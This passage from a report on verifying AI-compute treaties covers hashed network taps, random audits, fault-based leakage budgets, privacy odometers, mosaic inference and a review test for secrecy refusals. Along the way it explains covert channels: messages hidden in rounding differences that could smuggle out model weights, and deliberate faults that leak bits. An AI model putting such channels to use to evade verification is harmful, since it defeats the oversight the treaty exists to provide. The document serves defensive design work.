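2. The hashes go to the inspector. A glass splitter in the fiber gives the host a copy, and the host recomputes the hashes to make sure that the tap sent nothing else. A relay that the host controls removes signals hidden in the light or its timing.
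3. The host stores the original data and a log of what each stretch of traffic was.
4. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random, and the host feeds the matching data into an isolated set of computers in the same facility.
5. The host, the inspector and a third party each have their own computers there. All three sets check the data against the hashes, rerun the computation and test it against the treaty's rules.
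6. If the three verdicts agree, the answer goes to both sides. When nothing is wrong, it can be as short as a list of the hashes that the inspector asked about.

Baker and colleagues earlier sketched taps that log random samples of the data itself. Cankaya's taps keep no readable data, and nothing confidential leaves the building, even in encrypted form. The number of hashes may still reveal how busy the chips are, unless the taps send them at a constant rate. The host may label stretches of traffic as "prompt completion" or "file download" to help the inspector choose samples, and those labels count as releases too.

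Random sampling gives the inspector a lot of assurance for a small number of checks. If a fraction p of the host's records are false, n random checks find at least one false record with a probability of

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.1 percent, 3,000 checks have a 95 percent chance of success, however large the data center is. Cankaya argues that this is enough to deter a host that wants to keep its cheating secret, because one detected lie would expose it.

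The reruns have to match the original exactly. AI chips may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and if the inspector has to tolerate the resulting differences, a host could hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 million bits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a remedy in which the host records how it grouped and processed the work, so that the rerun can reproduce every bit and the check becomes a plain pass or fail.

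The system covers only chips that the inspector knows about. In a LessWrong discussion, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reader objected that a government and its companies could build secret data centers. Cankaya agreed that this was very important but treated it as a separate, mostly political problem.

### How much a fault can leak

If the three sets of computers disagree, the inspector sees that no verdict comes out. The inspector's engineers could exploit this by designing their computers to disagree whenever, say, the model has more than 100 layers. *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis* (Yen and Joye, 2000) describes this type of attack in cryptography, where an attacker can learn parts of a secret key from whether a device gives a correct answer after a temporary fault. In *Quid-Pro-Quo-tocols*, Huang, Katz and Evans (2012) accepted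 a similar leak of one bit in exchange for a much faster way to compute jointly on private data.

Cankaya likewise warns that each deliberate fault can leak one bit. He proposes that the two sides agree on a budget for faults and investigate if the rate exceeds it. He does not say how large the budget should be, but notes that even a leak of fewer than ten bits could matter, because the inspector's computers handle the model's weights and customers' data.

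Counting one bit per fault makes the budget look safer than it is. Suppose there are 10,000 audits a day and the budget allows a fault rate of 0.1 percent, or ten faults. If the inspector can see which audits failed, the choice of a single audit out of 10,000 carries 13.3 bits. Ten choices carry 133 bits, less about 22 because their order doesn't matter, which leaves 111. If the number of faults can vary around an average of ten, the limit is

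10,000 × H(0.001) ≈ 114 bits a day.

At that rate, the 200-bit recipe could leak in less than two days. Cankaya and colleagues already count leakage this way for the opposite problem, in which a host fakes hardware failures to smuggle information out. They allow 13 bits per failure because the host can choose exactly where a response breaks off.

The 114 bits are an upper limit, because genuine faults would use up part of the budget and the host might notice that one party's computers always caused the disagreements. A smaller budget helps less than it seems to, since ten faults a year, spread over 3.65 million audits, could still carry 196 bits, almost the whole recipe.

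Adding fake failures to mask a host's hidden signals, as Cankaya and colleagues suggest, would do little against a dishonest inspector. Ten random fake failures a day would lower the ceiling from 114 bits to about 94, and 100 would lower it to about 66. They would also cause many pointless investigations.

Hiding which audits failed would help much more. If the inspector learns only how many failed that day, from zero to ten, the 11 possible answers carry at most 3.5 bits. Over three years of daily reports, that could still add up to about 3,800 bits. If the inspector instead gets one figure at the end of each year, with a limit of ten failures a year, the three-year total is about 10 bits. The system could still raise an alarm at once if failures exceeded the limit.

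This makes it harder for the inspector to tell a broken computer from a lie. If the rules allow ten failures in 10,000 audits every day, a host could falsify about 0.1 percent of its records and pass them off as faults. At site A, that might hide the work of 180 chips, which would need more than 40 years to complete 10²⁶ operations. That is probably tolerable under a treaty about large training runs, but it may not be under one that bans certain uses of a finished model.

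### What exists and what is still on paper

Many parts of Cankaya's system already exist separately. Stock exchanges and telephone companies use network taps, and researchers at Rice University have used a programmable switch to remove hidden signals from network traffic. In nuclear verification, Philippe and colleagues' paper shows the apparatus from the first experiment with the zero-knowledge neutron method.

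The combination is much less mature. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation of their tap at about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 billion bits a second. They think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Cankaya describes the whole system as a working draft and leaves open how to install and power the auditing computers securely. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* outlines a similar design, but its prototype is also only planned.

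Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the auditing computers. The host would prove that a committed computation followed the rules, and the inspector's machines would never touch the data. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that existing systems work on models of up to about 13 billion parameters. Cankaya cites one that takes 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass through a model of that size. That may be fast enough to check a useful random sample of requests. He calculates that 100 chips could check about 11,000 requests a day, and that a day without failures would show with 95 percent confidence that less than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules.

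Standard proofs of this kind hide the weights but require the host to publish the model's design, which is part of the training recipe. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to keep the design private and cover training as well. They estimate that a proof of concept would take about 36 months and add roughly 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training. Their plan doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or training across several data centers, and it depends on solving 13 open problems.

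The table lists the choices roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Choice | Leakage after many visits | Cost to the inspector | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit quota | Grows with each new question | Fewer chances to catch cheating | Past treaties used it |
| Delayed reporting | Grows, but arrives out of date | Late warning | Usable now |
| Deletion dates | Limited only if inspectors comply | Slow diversion is harder to find | Usable now |
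| Separate teams | Grows at each site, without pooling | Misses cheating between sites | Usable now |
| Brewer–Nash rule | Each inspector knows one company's secrets | More staff, less experience | Usable now |
| Wide bands | Mostly changes of band | Can hide thousands of chips | Usable now |
| Fixed questions | Only changes in the answers | Host knows what goes unchecked | Usable now |
| Reused noise on a fixed calendar | One noisy figure a year | Old and imprecise figures | Usable now |
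| Information barrier | Very little if honest, up to one bit per answer if rigged | Hard to authenticate | Working devices, none authenticated by 2020 |
| Zero-knowledge warhead test | None in theory, but small errors add up | Needs a genuine reference warhead | Laboratory experiment |
| Commitments with on-site evaluation | Up to 114 bits a day in the example, far less if failed audits stay hidden | Misses secret data centers | Parts exist, whole system on paper |
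| Zero-knowledge proofs for AI | Whether each statement is true, and often the model's design | Slow, and misses secret data centers | Models of up to about 13 billion parameters |

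## Reviewing each release and testing claims that it completes a mosaic

Good designs limit how much each inspection can leak, but a real treaty would probably combine such inspections with chip counts, interviews and other releases that have no such limit. While inspections are running, someone has to decide whether each new item is safe to release given everything that has already been released.

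Two reviewers who redact the same document differently can together reveal what both meant to protect. *Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk* (Rollings and Oard, 2025) describes a classified message that William Cockell sent to Colin Powell in 1987. Officials released it twice and blacked out different passages each time. One version mentioned talks about restructuring Egypt's debts. The other hid the reference to Egypt but left in a question about whether American aircraft carriers in the Mediterranean were nuclear. A newspaper had already reported that Egypt had let a nuclear-powered American ship through the Suez Canal for the first time. Together, the three texts suggest that the United States was offering debt relief in return for passage. The second reviewer could have prevented this by checking the first version.

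### A ledger of releases

A release ledger gives every reviewer that history. For each item, the host records:

- what left the site, when, and how precise it was
- who received it, and who else is entitled to a copy
- which of the listed secrets it could help to reveal
- its cost in bits or in ε, if either measure applies
- anything the host refused or covered up, and the reason it gave.

The ledger also needs entries for what inspectors saw and heard, such as the route they walked and an engineer's answer about a stopped job. The host can share the first two kinds of entry with the inspector, who already knows those facts and can correct mistakes. The host should guard the rest closely, because a list of secrets next to the pieces that would reveal them is the kind of document the compilation rule describes, and it would save a spy years of work.

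Reviewers can't compare every new item with every earlier one. Each visit in the four-site regime produces six releases, so the ledger holds 288 entries after 48 visits. Those entries form 41,328 pairs and about 3.9 million groups of three. Reviewers can more easily start from each secret and list the pieces that would together reveal it.

An inspector can calculate the size of a training run from the number of chips, their speed, their utilization and the length of the run. The manufacturer publishes the speed. If the ledger already contains the chip count and the dates, utilization is the only missing piece, and a figure that was fairly harmless at the first visit is now one of the most sensitive on the site.

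Software can check some combinations that people would miss. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* gives three totals that are safe to release for some kinds of data but not for others. For racks, the equivalent totals would be that exactly one of racks W, X and Y is training, exactly one of Y and Z, and exactly one of X and Z. Because each rack is either training or not, these totals reveal that W and Z are training and X and Y are not. If the totals were of power draws instead, three of them could not determine the four racks' values.

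### Tracking a budget when the questions are not known in advance

The composition rules for differential privacy normally require the parties to fix the number of reports and each report's ε at the start. Inspectors rarely work that way, because a strange answer leads to more questions. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an analyst who keeps asking until an answer passes a threshold. This might take 3 questions or 3,000, so nobody can state a useful limit on the total beforehand.

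A privacy odometer gives an upper limit on the total privacy loss after each release. A privacy filter enforces a privacy budget by stopping releases before the total loss exceeds it.

Both are easy to build with simple addition. The odometer adds up the ε of every release, and the filter allows a new release only if the new total stays within the budget. Suppose the budget for the training share at one site is 1.2, enough for 12 quarterly reports at ε = 0.1. After the third report, the odometer shows 0.3. The inspector finds that report odd and asks for a more accurate one at ε = 0.4, which reduces the typical noise from 10 percentage points to 2.5. The odometer then shows 0.7. The remaining 0.5 is enough for only five more ordinary reports, so the inspector gets no reports at the last four visits.

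Rogers and colleagues proved that simple addition remains valid even if the inspector chooses each ε after seeing the earlier answers. *DDUO* (2021) likewise states that choosing this way adds nothing to the total. The advanced composition theorem gives lower totals for long series, but putting ε values chosen this way into its formula does not necessarily give a valid limit. A filter can come close to the theorem's totals, with slightly worse constants. An odometer sometimes has to show a slightly higher total than a filter, because it must be right after every release, including the one at which the inspector decides to stop. The increase is a factor of at most √(log log n), where n is the number of records, and this grows extremely slowly. These differences do not matter for 12 quarterly reports, where simple addition gives the lower total, but they would for daily ones.

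A host may want a warning before the budget runs out. *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Renyi Filter* (2020) describes how to use several filters with rising limits. With a budget of 1.2, the first filter might alert the host's reviewers at 0.4, the second might trigger a meeting between both sides at 0.8, and the third would stop the reports at 1.2.

*Actual Knowledge Gain as Privacy Loss in Local Privacy Accounting* (2023) proposes an odometer that depends on the answers as well as the questions. It compares the probability of the whole series of answers under the best-fitting and worst-fitting versions of the data. Suppose there are only two versions, and one answer shifts the odds between them by a factor of e^0.1 and the next shifts them back. Adding the two losses gives 0.2, but this odometer returns to zero because the inspector has learned nothing overall about which version is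 true. An inspector could therefore ask more questions, but the host would need to know the exact probability of every answer, which is realistic only for releases with deliberate noise.

A filter's decision to stop the reports reveals nothing new, because the inspector could have predicted it from the ε values they requested or from answers they had already seen.

### How a refusal can leak

Most refusals are less predictable. Suppose a host must refuse any answer that would reveal the exact power draw of a single hall. The inspector learns that three halls draw a total of 15 megawatts, then asks for the largest of the three draws, and the host refuses. If the largest were 8 megawatts, the answer would not show which hall it belonged to or how the other two divided the remaining 7. The answer would reveal a single hall's draw only if the largest were 5 megawatts, because then all three would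 have to be 5. The inspector can therefore infer from the refusal that each hall draws 5 megawatts.

The example comes from Shmatikov's lecture, with power draws in place of abstract numbers. In a second example, three secret numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor, meaning the person or program that decides whether to answer, refuses any answer that would narrow one of them down too far. It refuses to give the sum of the first two, so both must be very close to 0 or both very close to 100. It then gives the sum of the second and third, which is 50. The second number can't be close to 100, so the first two are close to 0 and the third is close to 50. A reviewer who recorded only the answers in the ledger, and not the refusal, would have seen a single harmless sum.

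A simulatable auditor avoids this problem by deciding whether to answer without looking at the true answer. It uses only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, all of which the inspector knows, so the inspector could work out the same decision. In the first example, one possible answer, 5 megawatts, would expose all three halls. The auditor would therefore refuse to give the largest draw whatever the true numbers were, so the refusal would reveal nothing about them.

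The drawback is that the host refuses many harmless questions. A strict auditor would never release a total of yes-or-no facts, such as how many racks in a group are training, because if all of them were, the total would reveal what each one is doing. The two sides could agree to accept a small risk instead. If each of ten racks is equally likely to be training or not, the chance that all ten are doing the same thing is 2 in 1,024, or about 0.2 percent. For three racks it is 25 percent. An auditor that accepts a risk of 1 percent would release the total for ten racks but not for three, and it still wouldn't need to look at the racks. Later methods try to withhold fewer answers. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) covers mixed questions about sums, maximums and minimums, while Pappachan, Zhang and colleagues aim for "full deniability" when part of a database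 is sensitive.

The FBI faced the same problem with its own files. American law lets it respond to requests for certain very sensitive records, such as those that would identify an informant, as if the records did not exist. The Justice Department used this exclusion rarely, 145 times in one year, or for 0.23 percent of requests. But the FBI keeps notes of every search. If it withholds requested notes only when it has hidden a file, withholding them reveals that the file exists.

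The FBI first tried to withhold all such notes on investigative files for 25 years, but a judge rejected this. *Shapiro et al v. Department of Justice* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2017) says the FBI had tried to "amass a haystack in which to hide" a few slips. The FBI then narrowed its claim to 42 requests by one man, Ryan Shapiro, all of which it had answered with "No Records". It withheld the notes on these requests whether or not a hidden file existed, and the court accepted this.

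Inspections need something similar. A host reveals least by refusing a whole class of questions, but a broad class can also hide a violation. The treaty should list narrow classes in advance, such as "the power draw of any single hall", and the host should refuse every question in the class at every site, even when the answer would not be sensitive.

### Red teams

Before an important release, the host asks a red team to try to guess its secrets. The team uses public sources, as the outside analysts did for the baseline estimate, plus the shared part of the ledger. Half of its members also get the item under review. If they guess a secret noticeably better than the other half, the host should round the item, delay it or find another way to answer the inspector's question.

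People who have worked through the ledger can't forget it, so the host soon runs out of analysts who haven't seen it. AI models are useful here because each run can start with no memory of earlier runs. A host can give a model the same sources a hundred times with the item and a hundred times without it, then compare the results.

Rollings and Oard built a test of this kind. They took 4,000 question-and-answer pairs from HotpotQA, a collection based on Wikipedia in which a reader normally has to combine two paragraphs to find the answer. Each answer stood for a secret. One of the two necessary paragraphs stood for a document awaiting release, and the other, together with eight unneeded paragraphs, stood for public knowledge. Four models tried to find the answer from all ten paragraphs. The researchers then replaced one sentence of the document at a time with "[REDACTED]" and checked whether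 the model could still find the answer.

| Model | Secrets found, out of 4,000 | No single removal stopped it | A single removal stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Retriever, built for this kind of question | 2,722 | 2,083 | 639 |
| GPT-4o | 2,370 | 1,380 | 990 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,935 | 903 | 1,032 |
| Simple neural network from 2018 | 1,697 | 1,436 | 261 |

The figures for the two language models come from a prompt that asked for one supporting sentence. In about three-quarters of the cases that Beam Retriever, the strongest model, solved, removing any single sentence did not stop it from finding the answer. Sometimes the document contained the same clue twice. In other cases the public paragraphs were enough, or the model may already have known the answer from its training.

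Trying every sentence is practical for a paragraph but takes a lot of computation for a large archive, so Rollings and Oard also examined which sentences the models selected. GPT-4o and Llama each picked a useful sentence in 54 percent of the cases where one existed, no better than random choice. Beam Retriever did so in 94 percent. A system that is good at finding a secret may therefore be poor at identifying which piece to withhold.

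A defense against one model also worked poorly against another. The removals that stopped GPT-4o stopped Beam Retriever in only 285 of the 639 cases where a removal could have worked, and no other model's removals did better. A host that tests its releases with a single AI model could easily become overconfident, since it doesn't know which model its rivals will use.

In a second experiment, the secrets were links in a network of facts, such as which actor won which award. The researchers picked 150 at random. All three models could infer 21 of them from the public facts alone, no model could infer another 46 even with the unreleased facts, and 35 would have needed more than one removal. A single removal made a difference for the remaining 48. When the researchers chose secrets that clustered around the same people and things, that number rose to 72 and a different model performed best. A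 host's secrets probably cluster too, because many of them concern the same few training runs.

A short list of secrets also makes the search faster. One of the models took 7,748 minutes to train on a larger network. When the researchers trained it to predict only one type of link, training took about 21 minutes on average and the model did almost as well.

These results come from experiments on Wikipedia facts that tested only one removal at a time. The language models date from 2024, and a Claude model's tracing of the elliptic-curve seeds in 2026 suggests that current models can infer much more. A host should treat the percentages as out of date but could still use the method with several current models and its own list of secrets. It would also have to decide how much risk to accept, which Rollings and Oard regard as a policy question.

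### When the mosaic becomes an excuse

With enough effort, a red team can connect almost any fact to some secret. A host that wants to hide a violation can use this to refuse any request from the inspector. The judge in the 2017 Shapiro case wrote that at one level "there is little or no limit" to the mosaic theory, because almost anything an agency does could be a tiny piece of some mosaic.

David Pozen, then a law student, made this criticism in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005. He accepted that the theory is "essentially valid", according to Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, but objected that agencies applied it in ways that nobody could prove wrong. In a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, he explained that an agency only has to claim that some unknown adversary might use the information in some unknown way. He added that people combine information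 all the time, so in a sense every secrecy case is a mosaic case. Jaffer (2010) writes in *The Mosaic Theory* that hardly anyone disputes the theory as a description of how facts combine, but that it becomes controversial when a government uses it as a reason to withhold records, silence people or collect information about them.

Pozen's worst example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*. After September 11, 2001, the government closed a group of deportation hearings to the press and public because details from them might be pieced together. The court allowed this without reviewing each hearing individually. In *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, by contrast, a reporter asked for statistics on search warrants that the FBI could use without immediately telling the target. The government replied that criminals could learn from the pattern. The judge examined that claim, found it too weak and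 ordered the release. At the time, Pozen knew of no other freedom of information case in which a mosaic argument had failed.

The government answers that judges should defer to intelligence agencies, which study what adversaries collect. A judge who sees one document can't know what it would complete, and the court in *North Jersey Media* cited judges' "inability to see the mosaic" as a reason to leave the decision to others. The argument also applies to inspectors, who don't know what else a rival has learned about the host. But Perlin (2020) replies in *Defense and Deference* that agencies are not neutral. The government has its own incentives to keep information secret, and the pressure of protecting national security makes even well-meaning officials too cautious about disclosure.

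Perlin also measured how much courts defer to agencies by grading the written justifications for withholding classified information in a sample of 106 cases. Courts sided with the government in 35 of 41 cases where the justification was clearly adequate, and in 16 of 21 where it was clearly inadequate. The difference was not statistically significant. The sample is small and includes secrecy claims of all kinds, but the result suggests that a host will have little reason to explain its secrecy claims if the reviewer simply defers.

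In 1982 FBI director William Webster warned that people could combine released records with each other or with their own knowledge to expose informants and investigations. He wrote about Operation Mosaic, a test the FBI had run to show that this danger was real. The Department of Justice's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2018) dates the operation to the mid-to-late 1970s and calls it a "research and public relations effort", so it may not have been a neutral experiment.

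Shapiro asked for the records in a separate lawsuit. The FBI had given him an internal list that marked 28 files as responsive or possibly responsive to one of his searches, then told him that the files were either irrelevant or destroyed. In *Ryan Noah Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019), the D.C. Circuit held that the FBI had not explained how it knew this and sent the case back. The opinion does not give the results of Operation Mosaic, but it shows how a stray release can help a requester challenge an agency. Shapiro used the list against the FBI, and the judges remarked that the FBI might never have had to hand it over.

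### A test for refusals

A treaty could require a host that refuses access on mosaic grounds to answer four questions:

1. What is the secret, in terms precise enough to score a guess?
2. What are the other pieces, and who has them?
3. How would someone get from the pieces to the secret?
4. How much better could an outsider guess the secret with the disputed item than without it, and how does that compare with the baseline?

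The fourth answer should include a number from the host's red team. Perlin similarly proposes that American agencies be required to tell the court how likely the harm is as well as how serious. The two sides could also agree on a threshold in advance. For example, the host might have to show that the item would at least double an outsider's chance of a correct guess and raise it above 20 percent. Without the second condition, an increase from one in a million to two in a million would meet the threshold.

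The host can't give these answers to the inspector because they contain the secret. It should give them to a reviewer whom both sides accepted before the dispute began and who examines the evidence on the host's premises. Giving an independent person access can greatly affect what is released. Perlin describes a lawsuit over 2,000 Pentagon documents about the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980. The court appointed a special master, an outside expert who examined a sample of the documents. The Pentagon then reconsidered and released many of them, including the text of an Associated Press news report.

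When evidence is private, the other side can't point out its errors. The court in the 2017 Shapiro case accepted a secret statement from the FBI, but noted that American judges generally dislike such statements for this reason. A treaty could let the reviewer bring engineers from a neutral state to question the host's reasoning. It should also give the reviewer a deadline of a day or two to decide, and the host should immediately hand over a cryptographic commitment to the disputed record so that it can't alter the record during the review.

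Two hypothetical refusals show how the test would work. In the first, the treaty limits each training run to 10²⁶ operations. The ledger shows that 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, worked on one run for 90 days. Utilization is normally between 25 and 50 percent, so the run used between 3.9 × 10²⁵ and 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The inspector asks for the exact utilization, and the host refuses. In the second, the host won't let inspectors into one hall at site C, saying that a view of the hall "could combine with other information to help an adversary".

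| Question | Utilization figure | Hall at site C |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Size of the run, to within 10 percent | None named |
| Other pieces | Chip count and dates in the ledger, speed from the manufacturer | "Other information" |
| Inference | Multiply the four numbers | None given |
| Correct guesses by 20 analysts | 1 with public sources, 6 with the ledger, 20 with the figure as well | Not tested |

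The host has good grounds for the first refusal. The utilization figure would give the inspector the last piece of the secret, and the inspector hardly needs the exact number, because the run broke the limit only if utilization was above 64 percent. The host could offer a pass/fail check of whether it was, which would settle the treaty question and reveal very little.

The second refusal fails on all four questions, and the hall matters to the treaty because it might hold thousands of undeclared chips. The reviewer should reject the refusal but let the host submit a narrower one, because a badly argued claim can still protect a real secret, as Iraq's refusals sometimes did. For example, the host might explain privately that an intelligence agency rents six racks in the hall. The host could then cover those racks and let the inspectors count everything else.

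The FBI's narrower claim succeeded in much the same way. The FBI explained how the 42 requests fitted together with hundreds of others that Shapiro had filed about animal rights extremism. The court noted that the risk depended only on what was already public, not on who was asking. A reviewer may need more evidence before deciding. In the same case, the judge agreed that FBI file numbers could be pieces of a mosaic but couldn't tell whether the numbers on 122 disputed pages were. An inspection dispute can't wait as long as this litigation, which was still going in December 2020, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the FBI to submit some records for the judge's private review (*Shapiro et al v. Department of Justice*, 2020).

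### After a secret has leaked

The reviewers will sometimes be wrong. The host can't recall a secret once another government has it, but it can often limit the damage. It should first check the ledger to see who received the pieces. If only one government could have combined them, the secret may still be worth protecting from everyone else, and the host should neither confirm nor deny press reports.

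The next step is to change the secret itself, if possible. A host can postpone a training run whose start date has leaked, or install a spare for the cooling pump that a saboteur would attack. It can't easily change a training recipe that works, but it can stop spending money to protect the parts that have leaked.

The reviewers then have to go through the other secrets again, because the leaked one can help reveal them. If the size of a run leaks, for instance, anyone who knows the chip count and the dates can calculate the utilization. Some releases that passed the review a year ago would fail it now, and future ones may need more rounding. The host should make such changes to a whole class of figures on a scheduled date, because starting to round a single number the week after a leak would confirm which number mattered.

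Finding the source of a leak is harder. The host could give each recipient a slightly different figure, so that a leaked copy would identify who had passed it on, but recipients who pooled their copies could average out the differences. It is safer to give everyone the same numbers and vary something harmless, such as the wording or the order of the paragraphs.
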